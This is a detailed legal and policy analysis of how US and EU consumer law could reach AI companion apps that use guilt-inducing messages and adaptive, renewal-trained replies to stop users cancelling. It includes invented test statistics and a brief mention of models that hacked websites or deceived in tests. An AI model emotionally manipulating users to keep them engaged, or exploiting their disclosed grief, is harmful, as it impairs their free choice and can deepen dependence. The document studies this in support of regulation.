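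The court then gave examples of how a courier's conduct could become aggressive. The courier might warn that the offer would get worse if the customer delayed, or say that the courier could get a bad rating from their employer if the customer did not sign. More generally, the court said that conduct which makes a consumer uncomfortable, or confuses their thinking about the decision, could be aggressive if it significantly impairs their freedom of choice.

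The courier's plea closely resembles the companion's, since both try to influence a decision about a contract by making a customer feel responsible for someone else's misfortune. The blacklist entry on a trader's livelihood does not cover a chatbot's claim to be lonely, but *Orange Polska* suggests that the general rule on aggressive practices can cover appeals to guilt. The company would point out that closing an app is easier than turning away a courier at the door. But the companion will not actually be lonely, while the courier may get a bad rating.

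### Does attachment give a company power?

The directive does not define a position of power. Emotional attachment alone is probably not enough to create one, because people are attached to football clubs and car brands that have no such power over them. Power implies that the trader can do something to the consumer, or withhold something from them, that they would find hard to bear.

A companion company decides what the character says and whether it continues to exist, and it can put parts of the relationship behind a paywall. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, with a different invented user for each app and no fixed script. Replika moved the conversation from friendship towards romance without being asked, and increasingly prompted the user to subscribe at moments of strong emotional or sexual engagement.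 My AI did not push its paid service at such moments. Character.AI sent reminder emails and follow-up messages after periods of inactivity, even though its user had disclosed abuse. The differences in users and conversations make the test a poor basis for ranking the apps, but it shows how a company can use attachment commercially.

The report cites Claire Boine's *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* (2025) in arguing that human-like features and targeted design worsen the imbalance of power between companies and users. It also relies on Boine's point that "purposeful" manipulation under the AI Act depends on a product's intended use, not the developer's state of mind. The UCPD is even more favourable to authorities because they can stop an aggressive practice without proving intention.

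The report makes little use of undue influence. It focuses on misleading claims, such as marketing a companion as if it had a mind, and concludes that the UCPD has limited force because it doesn't cover manipulative design. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a message sent as a user cancels, which looks much like the conduct the CJEU described in *Orange Polska*. The conclusion is fairer for features such as Replika's daily rewards and levels, which build a habit over months without pressing the user to make any particular decision.

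A better view is that a company has a position of power when the user is attached to the companion and the company controls how it responds to their decision to leave. This would exclude new users, even if they receive the same messages, because they are not yet attached.

### Exploiting a known misfortune

The factors in Article 9 include timing, persistence, threatening or abusive language, and barriers to ending a contract. Article 9(c) adds the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, if the trader is aware of it and uses it to influence a decision about the product.

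If a user has told the companion that her mother died in March, and it responds to her cancellation with "You've already lost your mum. Are you going to lose me too?", the message fits Article 9(c) almost perfectly. A standard message such as "I'll be sad without you" does not exploit the death, even if grief makes it more effective.

The company might say it was not aware of the death because no employee had read the chat. A court should reject that argument if the app stored the fact and used it to write the message. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 9(c) just by automating its sales pressure. The company's argument is stronger if the user mentioned the death once, months earlier, and the app did not use it to write the message.

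### The invented app's messages as undue influence

Timing is the authority's strongest factor, because a message sent while a subscriber is cancelling arrives when pressure can affect a decision about the contract. The messages also blame the user or portray the companion as hurt, which looks like active pressure. A neutral request to confirm the cancellation would not be active pressure.

Proving that the company held a position of power requires evidence about users' attachment to their companions, and the company's test may contain it. If the messages raised the share who kept paying by 3 percentage points among users who had talked to their companion for over a year, but hardly at all among new users, attachment would be a plausible explanation. If the effect were 1 point in both groups, ordinary politeness might explain it equally well, and it would be difficult to sustain the claim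 that the company exploited a position of power.

The authority also has to show that the messages *significantly* impaired freedom of choice, which is difficult when a user can press "cancel" again. As under the average consumer test, much depends on what share of departing subscribers the messages held back. A small share would probably not be enough, unless those users belonged to a vulnerable group whose average member would find the messages much harder to resist. The authority should therefore plead undue influence for long-term subscribers in general, and Article 5(3) as an alternative for those with depression, a recent bereavement or existing dependence.

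### Enforcement so far

The clearest European penalty against a companion company came under data protection law, not unfair practices law. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which runs Replika, €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy policy and weak age checks. The authority did not rule on whether Replika unfairly exploited attachment, so a consumer authority bringing such a case would probably have no direct precedent.

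Cases about other digital products have gone both ways. In 2018 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined Facebook partly for undue influence. It objected that Facebook had preselected broad data sharing and warned users who tried to limit the sharing that they would lose functions. Italian courts later annulled that part of the decision. In Germany, the Bamberg Higher Regional Court held on 5 February 2025 that slanted wording, repeated prompts and a misleading reject button together broke the national rule on aggressive practices, as Heuking (2026) reports. An authority would therefore do well to present the companion's messages together with any repeated prompts or obstacles in the cancellation process.

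## Getting the evidence from companies and from trials

Under both laws, the case against the guilt-inducing messages depends heavily on one randomised test that the company ran for its own purposes. A real regulator would not know at first whether such a test existed. For each legal element, the table lists the fact that would prove it and the record most likely to contain that fact.

| Legal element | Fact that would prove it | Record that holds the fact |
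|---|---|---|
| US: the practice causes injury | More users became dependent with the messages than without them | User-level results of the randomised test |
| US: the injury is substantial | Dependent users tried and failed to quit, or gave up friends, sleep or work | Deletion and return records, safety complaints, interviews with a sample of users |
| US: users could not reasonably avoid it | The company knew of the risk and users did not, or users had no way to turn the messages off | Internal test reports, sign-up screens, figures on who found and used the settings |
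| US: benefits do not outweigh it | Users lose little when the messages stop | Satisfaction and wellbeing results from the same test, engineers' cost estimates |
| EU: commercial practice | The company used the messages to keep subscribers | Retention targets, the memo approving the feature |
| EU: lack of professional diligence | The company carried on after learning of the harm | Dated test reports, staff warnings, minutes of the decision |
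| EU: distortion of the average consumer's decision | The messages held back a substantial share of subscribers who were trying to leave | Cancellation records for each test group |
| EU: vulnerable group | The messages affect the group more, and the company could foresee this | Results by age and prior distress, stored memories, advertising criteria |
| EU: undue influence | The company applied pressure at the moment of leaving, and attachment made it work | Rules that trigger the messages, results by length of use, sampled conversations |

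The results of the randomised test help with most of these elements. An investigator should ask for each user's results, because a slide with only two percentages doesn't show how the results varied by age or whether any users are missing. Neither law requires intent, so emails about the company's motives are useful mainly for showing when it learned of the harm.

### What to demand

A large app may run hundreds of randomised product tests, usually called A/B tests. The regulator should ask for a complete list of those that changed how the companion responds when a user says goodbye or cancels, including abandoned tests. A company that chooses which tests to hand over can mislead without falsifying anything. If it ran 20 tests of messages that had no effect, about one would probably show a "statistically significant" difference by chance.

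Retention targets are goals for how many users should still be active or paying after a given time. They help explain why a company kept a feature, but every subscription business has them, and they are not evidence of harm. A memo would be much stronger evidence against the company if it was written after the dependence results came in and approved the messages because they met the target.

Reward signals are the scores that a developer trains a model to increase. If one of them counts minutes of conversation or renewals, the company has trained its companion to keep people talking or subscribed. The regulator should ask how the company calculated and weighted each signal, and how the model behaved before and after training on it. The change in behavior is more informative than the signal's definition, because even a harmless-sounding signal such as users' ratings could train a companion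 to act as if it needs its users, who may rate that behavior highly.

For memory and persona settings, the most useful record is the complete text the model processed before replying. It shows whether an appeal to guilt came from the company's instructions, a stored fact about the user, or neither. The regulator needs dated versions because a company can rewrite a persona in minutes. If a supplier trained the model, the supplier will hold some of these records.

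Safety complaints should include warnings from employees as well as users. Complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is, but a dated warning from an engineer can prove that the company knew about it.

Finally, the regulator should ask for results split by users' age and by how distressed they were before the test. Suppose a tenth of the invented app's users had reported serious distress when they signed up. If the messages raised dependence from 6.0% to 8.0% among them, and from 1.11% to 1.33% among everyone else, the overall figures would still be 1.6% and 2.0%, but half of the 400 extra dependent people would come from that tenth. The company must have recorded distress before the test began, because the messages themselves might cause it.

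### Conversation logs and privacy

Users tell companions about affairs, illnesses and abuse, and few expect a government lawyer to read it. Removing names gives limited protection, because a divorce, a rare illness and a sister's job may together identify someone. A regulator therefore needs a good reason to ask for whole conversations. It doesn't have one for the central question of causation, because the randomised test needs only one line of data per user: test group, age band, prior distress, dependence score and subscription status.

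Investigators need logs to establish what the companion wrote, but a sample is usually enough. If 8% of replies to goodbyes blame the user or portray the companion as hurt, a random sample of 2,000 goodbyes would estimate that share to within about 1.2 percentage points. The company could remove names and supply only the goodbye, the reply and a few lines before them. If a companion encourages self-harm in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 will probably contain no examples, so investigators would also need a targeted search for rare events.

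For longer conversations, a regulator can ask for secure access, in which investigators work on a controlled computer and take away only counts and redacted extracts. The investigators should choose the random sample themselves, since the company could leave out the worst cases. Users can also donate their own logs, as they did for Nguyen and colleagues, but volunteers may differ from other users.

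US and EU law both restrict this kind of access. The FTC excluded from its study any information that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids a company to disclose. That law protects customers' messages held by certain communications providers. It is debatable whether a companion company is such a provider, because it takes part in the conversation rather than just carrying it. In the EU, data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and sex life, which fills many of these logs.

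Users may delete their chats, and companies may delete old ones on a schedule, so a regulator should ask the company to preserve its records before arguing about which ones it must hand over.

### The FTC's study of AI companions

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their AI companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which it says authorises studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, had already called for a market study of the bots' effects on children's mental health.

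A 6(b) order is compulsory. According to the FTC's memo on its powers (2025), a company that receives a notice of default has 30 days to comply, then owes a penalty for each further day it fails to do so.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gives each company 45 days to provide sworn answers, most of them covering the period since January 2022. The FTC asks whether the company has linked engagement to revenue, and which features it introduced to make chats longer or more frequent. It also asks how the company trained its models, what instructions it gave the most popular characters and how the product uses memories. The company must hand over its assessments of harm, documents about concerns its staff raised, and de-identified complaints. It must also explain its reasons for rejecting any precautions.

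The order sets no start date for research on harm or engagement, and it expressly includes A/B tests. The FTC defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect, including one from "extended or excessive use", so a company could hardly withhold a study of dependence by arguing that dependence isn't a recognised illness. Regulators anywhere could use this wording.

The order has some gaps for a case about emotional dependence. The FTC asks for usage at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles, but if only 2% of users are dependent, even the 95th percentile may reveal little about them. It asks for results by age but not by prior distress. The order doesn't mention reward signals, although a full answer about training should cover them. The FTC also requests a sample of companion messages about subjects such as the product's features and risks, but this sample may contain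 no goodbyes.

### Should enforcement wait for the study?

In June 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex that a 6(b) study usually takes about five years but that he expected this one to appear in 2027. He said the FTC had chosen only a few companies because he did not want the study to describe an industry that had since changed. He also said the companies were cooperating and the FTC was already receiving data. He wanted the FTC to learn how chatbots work, then what consumers expect of them, and only then bring cases based on established legal principles.

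The FTC's study is a reasonable way to approach an unfamiliar market, especially because losing the first case could discourage others. But consumers' expectations matter most in deception cases, and Ferguson said the answers would help the FTC judge whether companies' claims were false. Under the unfairness test, expectations matter mainly in deciding whether users could have avoided the harm. The study is unlikely to establish whether one company's messages made its users dependent.

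Section 6(f) of the FTC Act bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information it learns about companies. The FTC may share this information with other federal and state law enforcement agencies if they certify that they will keep it confidential.

A long delay would also prevent the FTC from recovering some users' money, because it generally has three years from an unfair practice to begin a case that could lead to refunds. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by June. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October did not wait for the study. They include Iowa, Arizona and Montana, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

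The better course is to investigate particular companies now and decide later whether to sue. That fits FTC commissioner Mark Meador's statement when the study began that he expected "appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries" to follow if the facts justified them.

### Demands in a specific investigation

To investigate a suspected unfair practice, the FTC's consumer protection staff use a civil investigative demand, which can compel a company to produce documents, answer written questions under oath and send people to testify. The statute requires each demand to state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, and to describe any documents it seeks clearly enough for the company to identify them.

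A regulator will find it easier to request evidence after describing the practice in one sentence. For the invented app, the main request could cover all tests, since a given date, in which the companion's reply to a goodbye or cancellation differed between user groups. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information, including a model supplier or a former employee.

The company normally has 20 days to ask the FTC to change or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. The statute covers existing material, written answers and testimony but doesn't mention new experiments, so at this stage the FTC can't require a company to test its messages if it never has.

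The FTC sent demands of this kind to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, though news reports called them subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies had received similar demands.

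CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the subpoenas are part of an investigation the FTC opened in the summer. The investigation concerned incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and its reported subjects did not include emotional dependence. But OpenAI is also one of the seven companies in the 6(b) study, so the FTC evidently thinks it can study a company and investigate it at the same time.

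### The powers of EU authorities

European consumer authorities have no exact counterpart to the 6(b) study, but they have broad powers in specific cases. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* sets the minimum powers they must have in cross-border cases. An app that sends the same unlawful messages to users in at least three member states at once would normally qualify as a cross-border case.

An authority must be able to obtain any relevant document or data, wherever the company stores it, and to require information from other people and businesses. It can inspect premises, take copies and ask staff to explain what they find. It can also buy a service under a false identity and "inspect, observe, study, disassemble or test" it. Investigators could open accounts, say goodbye several hundred times and record the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. That would establish what the app sends,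 but not how a year of use affects people.

The powers must be proportionate to the harm, and national law may require an authority to get a court's permission first. An authority that needs information from another member state can ask its counterpart there, which normally has 30 days to reply.

Inspections are of little use against a company with no office in the EU, and all five companies in the Dublin study are based outside it. The FTC can help with the three American companies, because US law allows it to use its investigative powers on behalf of foreign consumer agencies.

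The European Commission can coordinate national authorities but can't enforce these rules itself. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission has proposed a new cooperation regulation alongside the DFA. Under this proposal, the Commission could investigate large cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU.

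### What each kind of study can prove

A company's own randomised test is usually the best evidence of causation, because it is large and involves real users. Its main weakness is that the company decides what to measure. Most product tests record retention and revenue. A two-week test may also end before anybody becomes dependent. If the company changed the goodbye messages and the price in the same test, nobody can separate their effects.

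An independent trial can measure outcomes the company chose to ignore, such as time spent with friends. It is also harder to dismiss as biased in the company's favour or as a marketing exercise. But the researchers may have to build an imitation of the app or recruit people who have never used one. They would need about 17,300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the invented app's effect. They would also struggle to justify giving people messages they suspect are harmful. If the company cooperates, the researchers can avoid that problem by randomly withholding the messages from existing users.

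Some companies will have changed the product without running a randomised test. Suppose the invented company removed the messages in a March update and dependence fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. The update might have caused the fall, but so might spring weather or an influx of new users. Releasing the update in some countries before others helps to separate these explanations. If dependence fell by 0.4 points in countries that received the update and by 0.3 points in countries still waiting for it, the update probably accounts for only 0.1 points. That estimate assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

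Dose-response analysis tests whether people who receive more of something suffer more harm. Simply comparing users by how many goodbye messages they received would be badly misleading. A dependent user who tries to leave every night, fails and tries again will receive more messages than someone who rarely opens the app, so the number would rise with dependence even if the messages had no effect. The company would have to assign the dose at random, for instance by dividing users into groups that receive the messages after none, a third, two-thirds or all of their goodbyes. A steady rise in dependence across those groups would be strong evidence that the messages contribute to it.

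Case reports can include details that a rate leaves out, such as a student dropping a course or a man cancelling three times and coming back each time. The FTC needs such evidence to prove that dependence is a substantial injury. But people who contact a lawyer or a journalist are rarely typical, and their accounts can't establish what would have happened without the messages. The regulator should therefore interview random samples of dependent users from both groups, using interviewers who don't know who received the messages.

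### The margin of error in the invented app's test

The 0.4-point difference in dependence is an estimate, and another 200,000 users would have produced a slightly different one. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval. If a company repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For two groups of equal size n, with rates p₁ and p₂, the interval is approximately:

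(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n}

With p₁ = 0.020, p₂ = 0.016 and n = 100,000, the difference is 0.0040 ± 0.0012, or about 0.28 to 0.52 percentage points. This gives the range of 5,700 to 10,300 extra dependent users. Chance would be an unlikely explanation even if the company had measured dozens of other outcomes and reported only this one.

Suppose an independent team found the same rates with 500 people per group. Ten people in the group that received the messages would be dependent, compared with eight in the group that did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.25 to +2.05 points. Applied to the whole app, the result would be compatible with the messages preventing 25,000 cases of dependence or causing 41,000, so it would not show whether they increase or reduce dependence. The company could truthfully announce that an independent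 trial had found "no significant effect", and a court might take that as evidence of safety. The regulator's expert should show the judge the whole interval, which includes the 0.4-point difference found in the company's own test.

### How dropout could overturn the result

The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes the company knows which users became dependent, which may be untrue if some never answered the final questionnaire.

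Suppose 5% of each group, or 5,000 people, did not answer, and the company counted them all as not dependent. Suppose also that 4% of the nonrespondents in the group that received the messages had become dependent, and 12% of those in the other group. That adds 200 people to the first group's 2,000 and 600 to the second group's 1,600. Both groups then have 2,200 dependent users, and the effect disappears.

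This could happen if dependent users who receive no guilt-inducing messages find it easier to delete the app and move to a rival, and so never see the questionnaire. Similar users who receive the messages would stay and answer it. The messages would then have changed who was counted without making anyone more dependent.

The regulator should worry more when more people are missing. If 1% of each group did not answer, dependence among the missing would have to be 40 points higher in the group without the messages to cancel out the result. A gap that large is hard to believe. If 20% did not answer, a gap of 2 points would be enough. Dropout can also hide harm, for instance if dependent people who received the messages were too ashamed to reply.

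The regulator can check by contacting 500 randomly chosen missing people from each group and paying them to answer. That would be enough to reveal a gap as large as 8 points if most of them replied. The subscription result doesn't have this weakness, because billing records cover everyone.

### How a poor scale could overturn it

A scale for a rare condition can produce mostly false alarms and still give a useful comparison. Suppose the company's questionnaire detects 80% of dependent users but also wrongly flags 1.5% of everyone else. Then only about 100 of the 1,600 people flagged in the group without the messages would be dependent, and about 500 of the 2,000 in the other group. The company could tell a court that most of the flagged users were not dependent. But false alarms would be almost equally common in both groups, so they would have little effect on the difference between them.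 The true difference would be about 0.5 points, slightly more than the test found.

A scale that makes more mistakes in one group than in the other could seriously distort the result. It might include a question about whether the user would feel guilty about leaving the companion. The messages are designed to produce that guilt, so they could push users over the threshold for dependence without making it harder for them to cut back or displacing anything in their lives. If the scale wrongly flagged 1.0% of non-dependent users without the messages and 1.4% with them, that would account for the whole 0.4-point difference. A test with 10 million users would measure the difference more precisely but would not correct the error.

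To rule this out, the regulator should get the answers to each question and recalculate the result without the questions about guilt. It should also try slightly higher and lower thresholds, in case the company or its critics chose the one that suited them. The most convincing check would be for psychologists to interview random samples of flagged and unflagged users from both groups, without knowing who had received the messages. If the extra 400 people say they tried and failed to cut back and lost parts of their lives at about the same rate as other flagged users, the scale probably measures dependence. If they mostly report feeling guilty, the regulator has evidence of pressure but not of the injury it meant to prove.

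## Where the tests fail when a model adapts to each user

The case against the invented app is unusually simple because the company can switch one kind of message on or off. Suppose it replaces the guilt-inducing messages with a system that learns which reply keeps each user subscribed. The companion scolds one user for leaving, promises to tell another a secret, and tells a third that nobody else understands him. This adaptation creates six difficulties for the unfairness test and the UCPD. Most have a workable answer in existing law, but some answers depend on records that companies may not keep.

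### No two users receive the same message

A complaint that the company "blames users for leaving" would now describe only some of the replies, and no list of harmful wordings would ever be complete.

The regulator could treat the training objective as the practice, since rewarding a model for renewals is a single decision that affects every user, but that target is too broad. Every subscription business wants renewals, and the same reward may teach a companion to remember birthdays. The company could then count everything users like about the result as a benefit, much as it could if the regulator challenged warmth.

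The policy that selects replies is a better target. In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here are replies to the user. The regulator can challenge the part of the policy that, when a user tries to leave, selects the reply most likely to keep that user, without the company having checked whether such replies cause dependence. This rule is the same for every user, even though the wording of the replies varies.

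A company can test a rule that chooses replies to retain users by applying it to half its users and ignoring retention when choosing replies for the other half. If 2.0% of the first group and 1.6% of the second became dependent, the rule would account for the difference, even if no two people had received the same message. Neither the UCPD nor the FTC Act requires a regulator to trace an injury to a particular sentence. The UCPD's definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct", and in *Neovi* the FTC challenged the general practice of creating unverified cheques, although every cheque was different.

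This answer works less well if the company has no special rule for goodbyes and the behaviour comes from general training. The regulator then has to compare two versions of the whole model and describe the practice as releasing the more harmful one. That framing is reasonable if, as Goutbeek argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, the effects of companions depend heavily on design choices. But the regulator would again have to weigh the whole product's benefits.

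### An average consumer whom nobody resembles

Suppose there are ten kinds of appeal to stay, and each works on a different tenth of the people trying to leave. A company that sends everyone the same appeal keeps 10% of them. A system that picks the right appeal for each person half the time keeps 50%. Yet a court that examined the appeals one by one could find that none would sway the average consumer, since each fails on nine people in ten.

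Article 5(3) of the UCPD protects certain vulnerable groups, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people who share a weak point may have no age, illness or other listed characteristic in common. The problem is smaller under the American test, which doesn't use an average consumer and lets the FTC add up injuries to people who were susceptible for different reasons.

A European authority should ask how the average consumer would respond to the whole system. A reasonably circumspect person still has weak points, and a system that searches for them will often find one. Article 8 supports this approach because it requires courts to judge an aggressive practice "in its factual context, taking account of all its features and circumstances". The authority could also ask the company to compare personalised appeals with appeals chosen at random. In the example, the 40-point gap would measure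 what personalisation added.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, also holds that vulnerability depends on a person's situation. That view could lead courts to judge a practice by its effect on the person it targeted. The usual objection to such an individual benchmark, that a trader can't predict every customer's reactions, is weak when the trader has built a system to predict them. But the UCPD refers to averages, so courts would probably need new legislation to adopt an individual benchmark.

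### Nobody chose the words

After six months of training to increase renewals, the companion might start mentioning a user's dead mother whenever he tries to cancel. No engineer wrote or wanted those messages, and the company might be appalled by them.

That would not be a defence under either law. The FTC has to prove what a practice causes, not why the company adopted it. In the case of the Hungarian cable customer, the CJEU similarly held that it did not matter whether the company had given him the wrong date deliberately.

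Knowledge still affects parts of a case. Professional diligence depends on what a careful trader would have done, Article 5(3) on what the trader could foresee, and Article 9(c) on whether the trader was aware of a misfortune it exploited. In the United States, after ordering a company to stop an unfair practice, the FTC can ask a court to compensate consumers only if a reasonable person would have known that the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent".

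The regulator can deal with this by establishing when the company had reason to expect the problem. Before launch, the company could not have predicted the remark about the user's mother. But since De Freitas and colleagues published their audit in 2025, any company that rewards a companion for keeping users has had reason to expect the companion to put some form of emotional pressure on them. Failing to look for that pressure could itself be a lack of diligence.

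Similarly, the European Commission's proposed DFA would let users switch off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or that companies could reasonably foresee would encourage it.

A duty to look for harm could be unfair to small companies. A company with 20,000 users cannot run a trial that needs 17,300 people per group, but it can simulate a few hundred goodbyes and read the replies, as in the farewell study. A court should expect more from a company with 2 million users.

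### Harm that no single message causes

In the invented company's original test, the messages made 1 user in 250 dependent over three months. If each user received one message a day and every message contributed equally, each message would have carried a risk of about 1 in 22,500. A company could plausibly call the risk from each message trivial.

The regulator should therefore assess the messages over the period in which the harm develops. The FTC's 1980 statement allows for small harms to many people but doesn't mention small harms to one person over many days. Still, the word "practice" surely covers repeated conduct. A hundred late-night calls from a debt collector are harassment, even though one is only a nuisance. The UCPD lists persistence among the signs of an aggressive practice, and each subscription renewal gives a European authority a definite economic decision to link to months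 of messages.

A longer period has a drawback for the FTC because it gives users more time to notice what is happening and leave. The FTC should fix the period before seeing the results, or the company will accuse it of choosing the month when the difference looked largest.

### The model has changed before the investigation

Suppose the companion pressures users to stay from January to March, the company retrains it in June, and investigators open accounts in September. The investigators say goodbye 500 times and get a polite reply each time. The earlier practice may still have been unlawful, but nobody can observe it anymore.

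The FTC can issue its own complaint against a company that "has been or is using" an unfair practice. But to seek an injunction in federal court, it must have reason to believe that the company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the Third Circuit held that past conduct alone is not enough. A company that has retrained its companion could therefore argue that the FTC can't get an injunction. The FTC's best response is that the company still rewards the model for renewals, so the next round of training could bring back the pressure on users. This is another reason to describe the practice as a rule for selecting replies.

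To prove what happened, investigators need the old versions of the model, the persona, the selection rule and the memories the app supplied, plus a company log of which version each user received. They still could not recreate a particular conversation exactly, because a chatbot's wording is usually partly random. But they could replay 1,000 goodbyes with the old version and estimate how often it pressured users.

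Neither Section 5 nor the UCPD contains a general duty to keep old models in case of an investigation, and an outside supplier may retire a model without asking the companion company. Keeping every memory would preserve intimate information that users wanted to delete. A sensible compromise would be to keep the models and settings for several years but only a small, de-identified sample of memories. Until a law requires this, a regulator has to act quickly or rely on whatever the company happened to save.

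### The user helped to create the character

A user asks for a jealous girlfriend, writes in her profile that she can't bear to be alone, and gives high ratings to replies in which she begs him to stay. When he later finds it hard to leave, the company says he got what he asked for.

Randomisation can separate the company's contribution from the user's. Suppose 10% of users in each group had created possessive characters before the test began. If dependence among these users was 9% with the company's retention rule and 5% without it, the rule increased dependence even among people who wanted possessiveness. If the rule had no effect on anyone else, the overall effect would still be 0.4 percentage points, but every additional dependent user would be someone who had chosen a possessive character.

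That result would establish causation but leave open whether the users had consented. The FTC would have to show that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, even though they chose the trait that led to it. It could argue that they chose a story without knowing that the company had tuned the ending to stop them cancelling, and that enjoying a jealous character does not necessarily mean agreeing to the company's later use of jealousy as a sales technique.

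The most useful distinction here is between fiction and a real decision. A companion can act jealous within a story without threatening the user's freedom to leave. But when the user starts to cancel, the company should make the companion drop the character's objections, unless the user has clearly asked to continue the scene. If the company does that and the user still comes back, an unfairness case against it would be weak.

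### Which difficulties are new

Companies have long been responsible for salespeople who change their pitch to suit each customer. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court held that a company remained responsible for its salespeople's false claims even if it had tried to prevent them. A company has less excuse for an adaptive chatbot, since it can inspect and retrain the chatbot.

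Product law also deals with harmful designs. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which a 20-year-old woman blamed her childhood addiction on the design of Instagram and YouTube, not just on what other people had posted there. In March 2026 the court found Meta and Google mainly responsible for the psychological harm and awarded $6 million. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised.

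| Difficulty | Older counterpart | What an adaptive companion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Different words for each user | A salesperson with a different pitch at every door | Little, and the company may have better records |
| One person's weak point | Salespeople and targeted adverts that look for it | Users confide in the product, which can try out appeals on them every day |
| No intention | False claims by salespeople, dangers a manufacturer should have known about | Harmful behaviour can emerge before any employee knows of it |
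| Gradual harm | Cigarettes, repeated debt-collection calls | Little |
| A changed model | A redesigned product | The old version can disappear from every phone at once |
| A character the user shaped | A product the customer modified | The company invites the changes and may train on the results |

The most novel difficulty in practice is that old versions of a companion disappear. An investigator could buy a second-hand tractor made twenty years earlier, but no user has a copy of last spring's companion. The most novel difficulty in principle is that users help shape the character, and therefore the pressure it puts on them.

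### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU already has a law that partly repairs these weaknesses. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and two of its bans could apply to companions. Article 5(1)(a) has four elements:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
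3. A person consequently takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike Article 5(3) of the UCPD, it expressly protects a single vulnerable person as well as a group, but its list of vulnerabilities leaves out ordinary loneliness and grief.

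These bans apply to any technique the system uses, so they cover conversation as well as buttons. They also don't require a transactional decision. Someone who uses a free companion and gives up his friends for it could be covered by Article 5(1)(a), even though the UCPD might not protect him. *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* (Pappalardo, 2025) uses significant harm as the dividing line between the two laws. If a manipulative chatbot only leads a consumer into an unwanted purchase, only the UCPD applies. If the financial loss is modest but the damage to psychological health is significant, both laws may apply. The AI Act also allows higher fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

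A $15 subscription is not a significant harm to most people, so an authority would have to rely on the dependence to meet the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which don't bind courts, significant harm can be psychological. The guidelines tell authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Under the guidelines, harm can also accumulate. One example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

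That example helps, but it leaves open whether dependence is enough without a more serious result. The authority should therefore prove what dependent users have already lost, as in an FTC case, rather than rely on a questionnaire score or a 1 in 250 risk.

The words "purposefully manipulative" cause another difficulty. The Act covers techniques with a distorting effect, and a recital explains that the company need not have intended the harm. But a company whose model learned to manipulate users by itself will say that the technique had no purpose. Boine argues that purpose can be judged by what the product is for. That purpose is obvious when a system selects replies to prevent cancellations, but less clear when it was trained only to please its users.

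The recital also allows for outside factors that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A company will probably argue that the user's own character settings are such a factor. That argument should fail if the company offered "possessive" as an option, but it might succeed if the user worked hard to get round the company's safeguards. Article 5 deals fairly well with varied wording, individual weaknesses and gradual harm. It does little about a changed model and does not settle the argument about the user's role.

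### Does Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act reach conversation?

Article 10 of the proposed DFA would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the wording resembles a rule in the Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including an AI companion company that doesn't run a platform.

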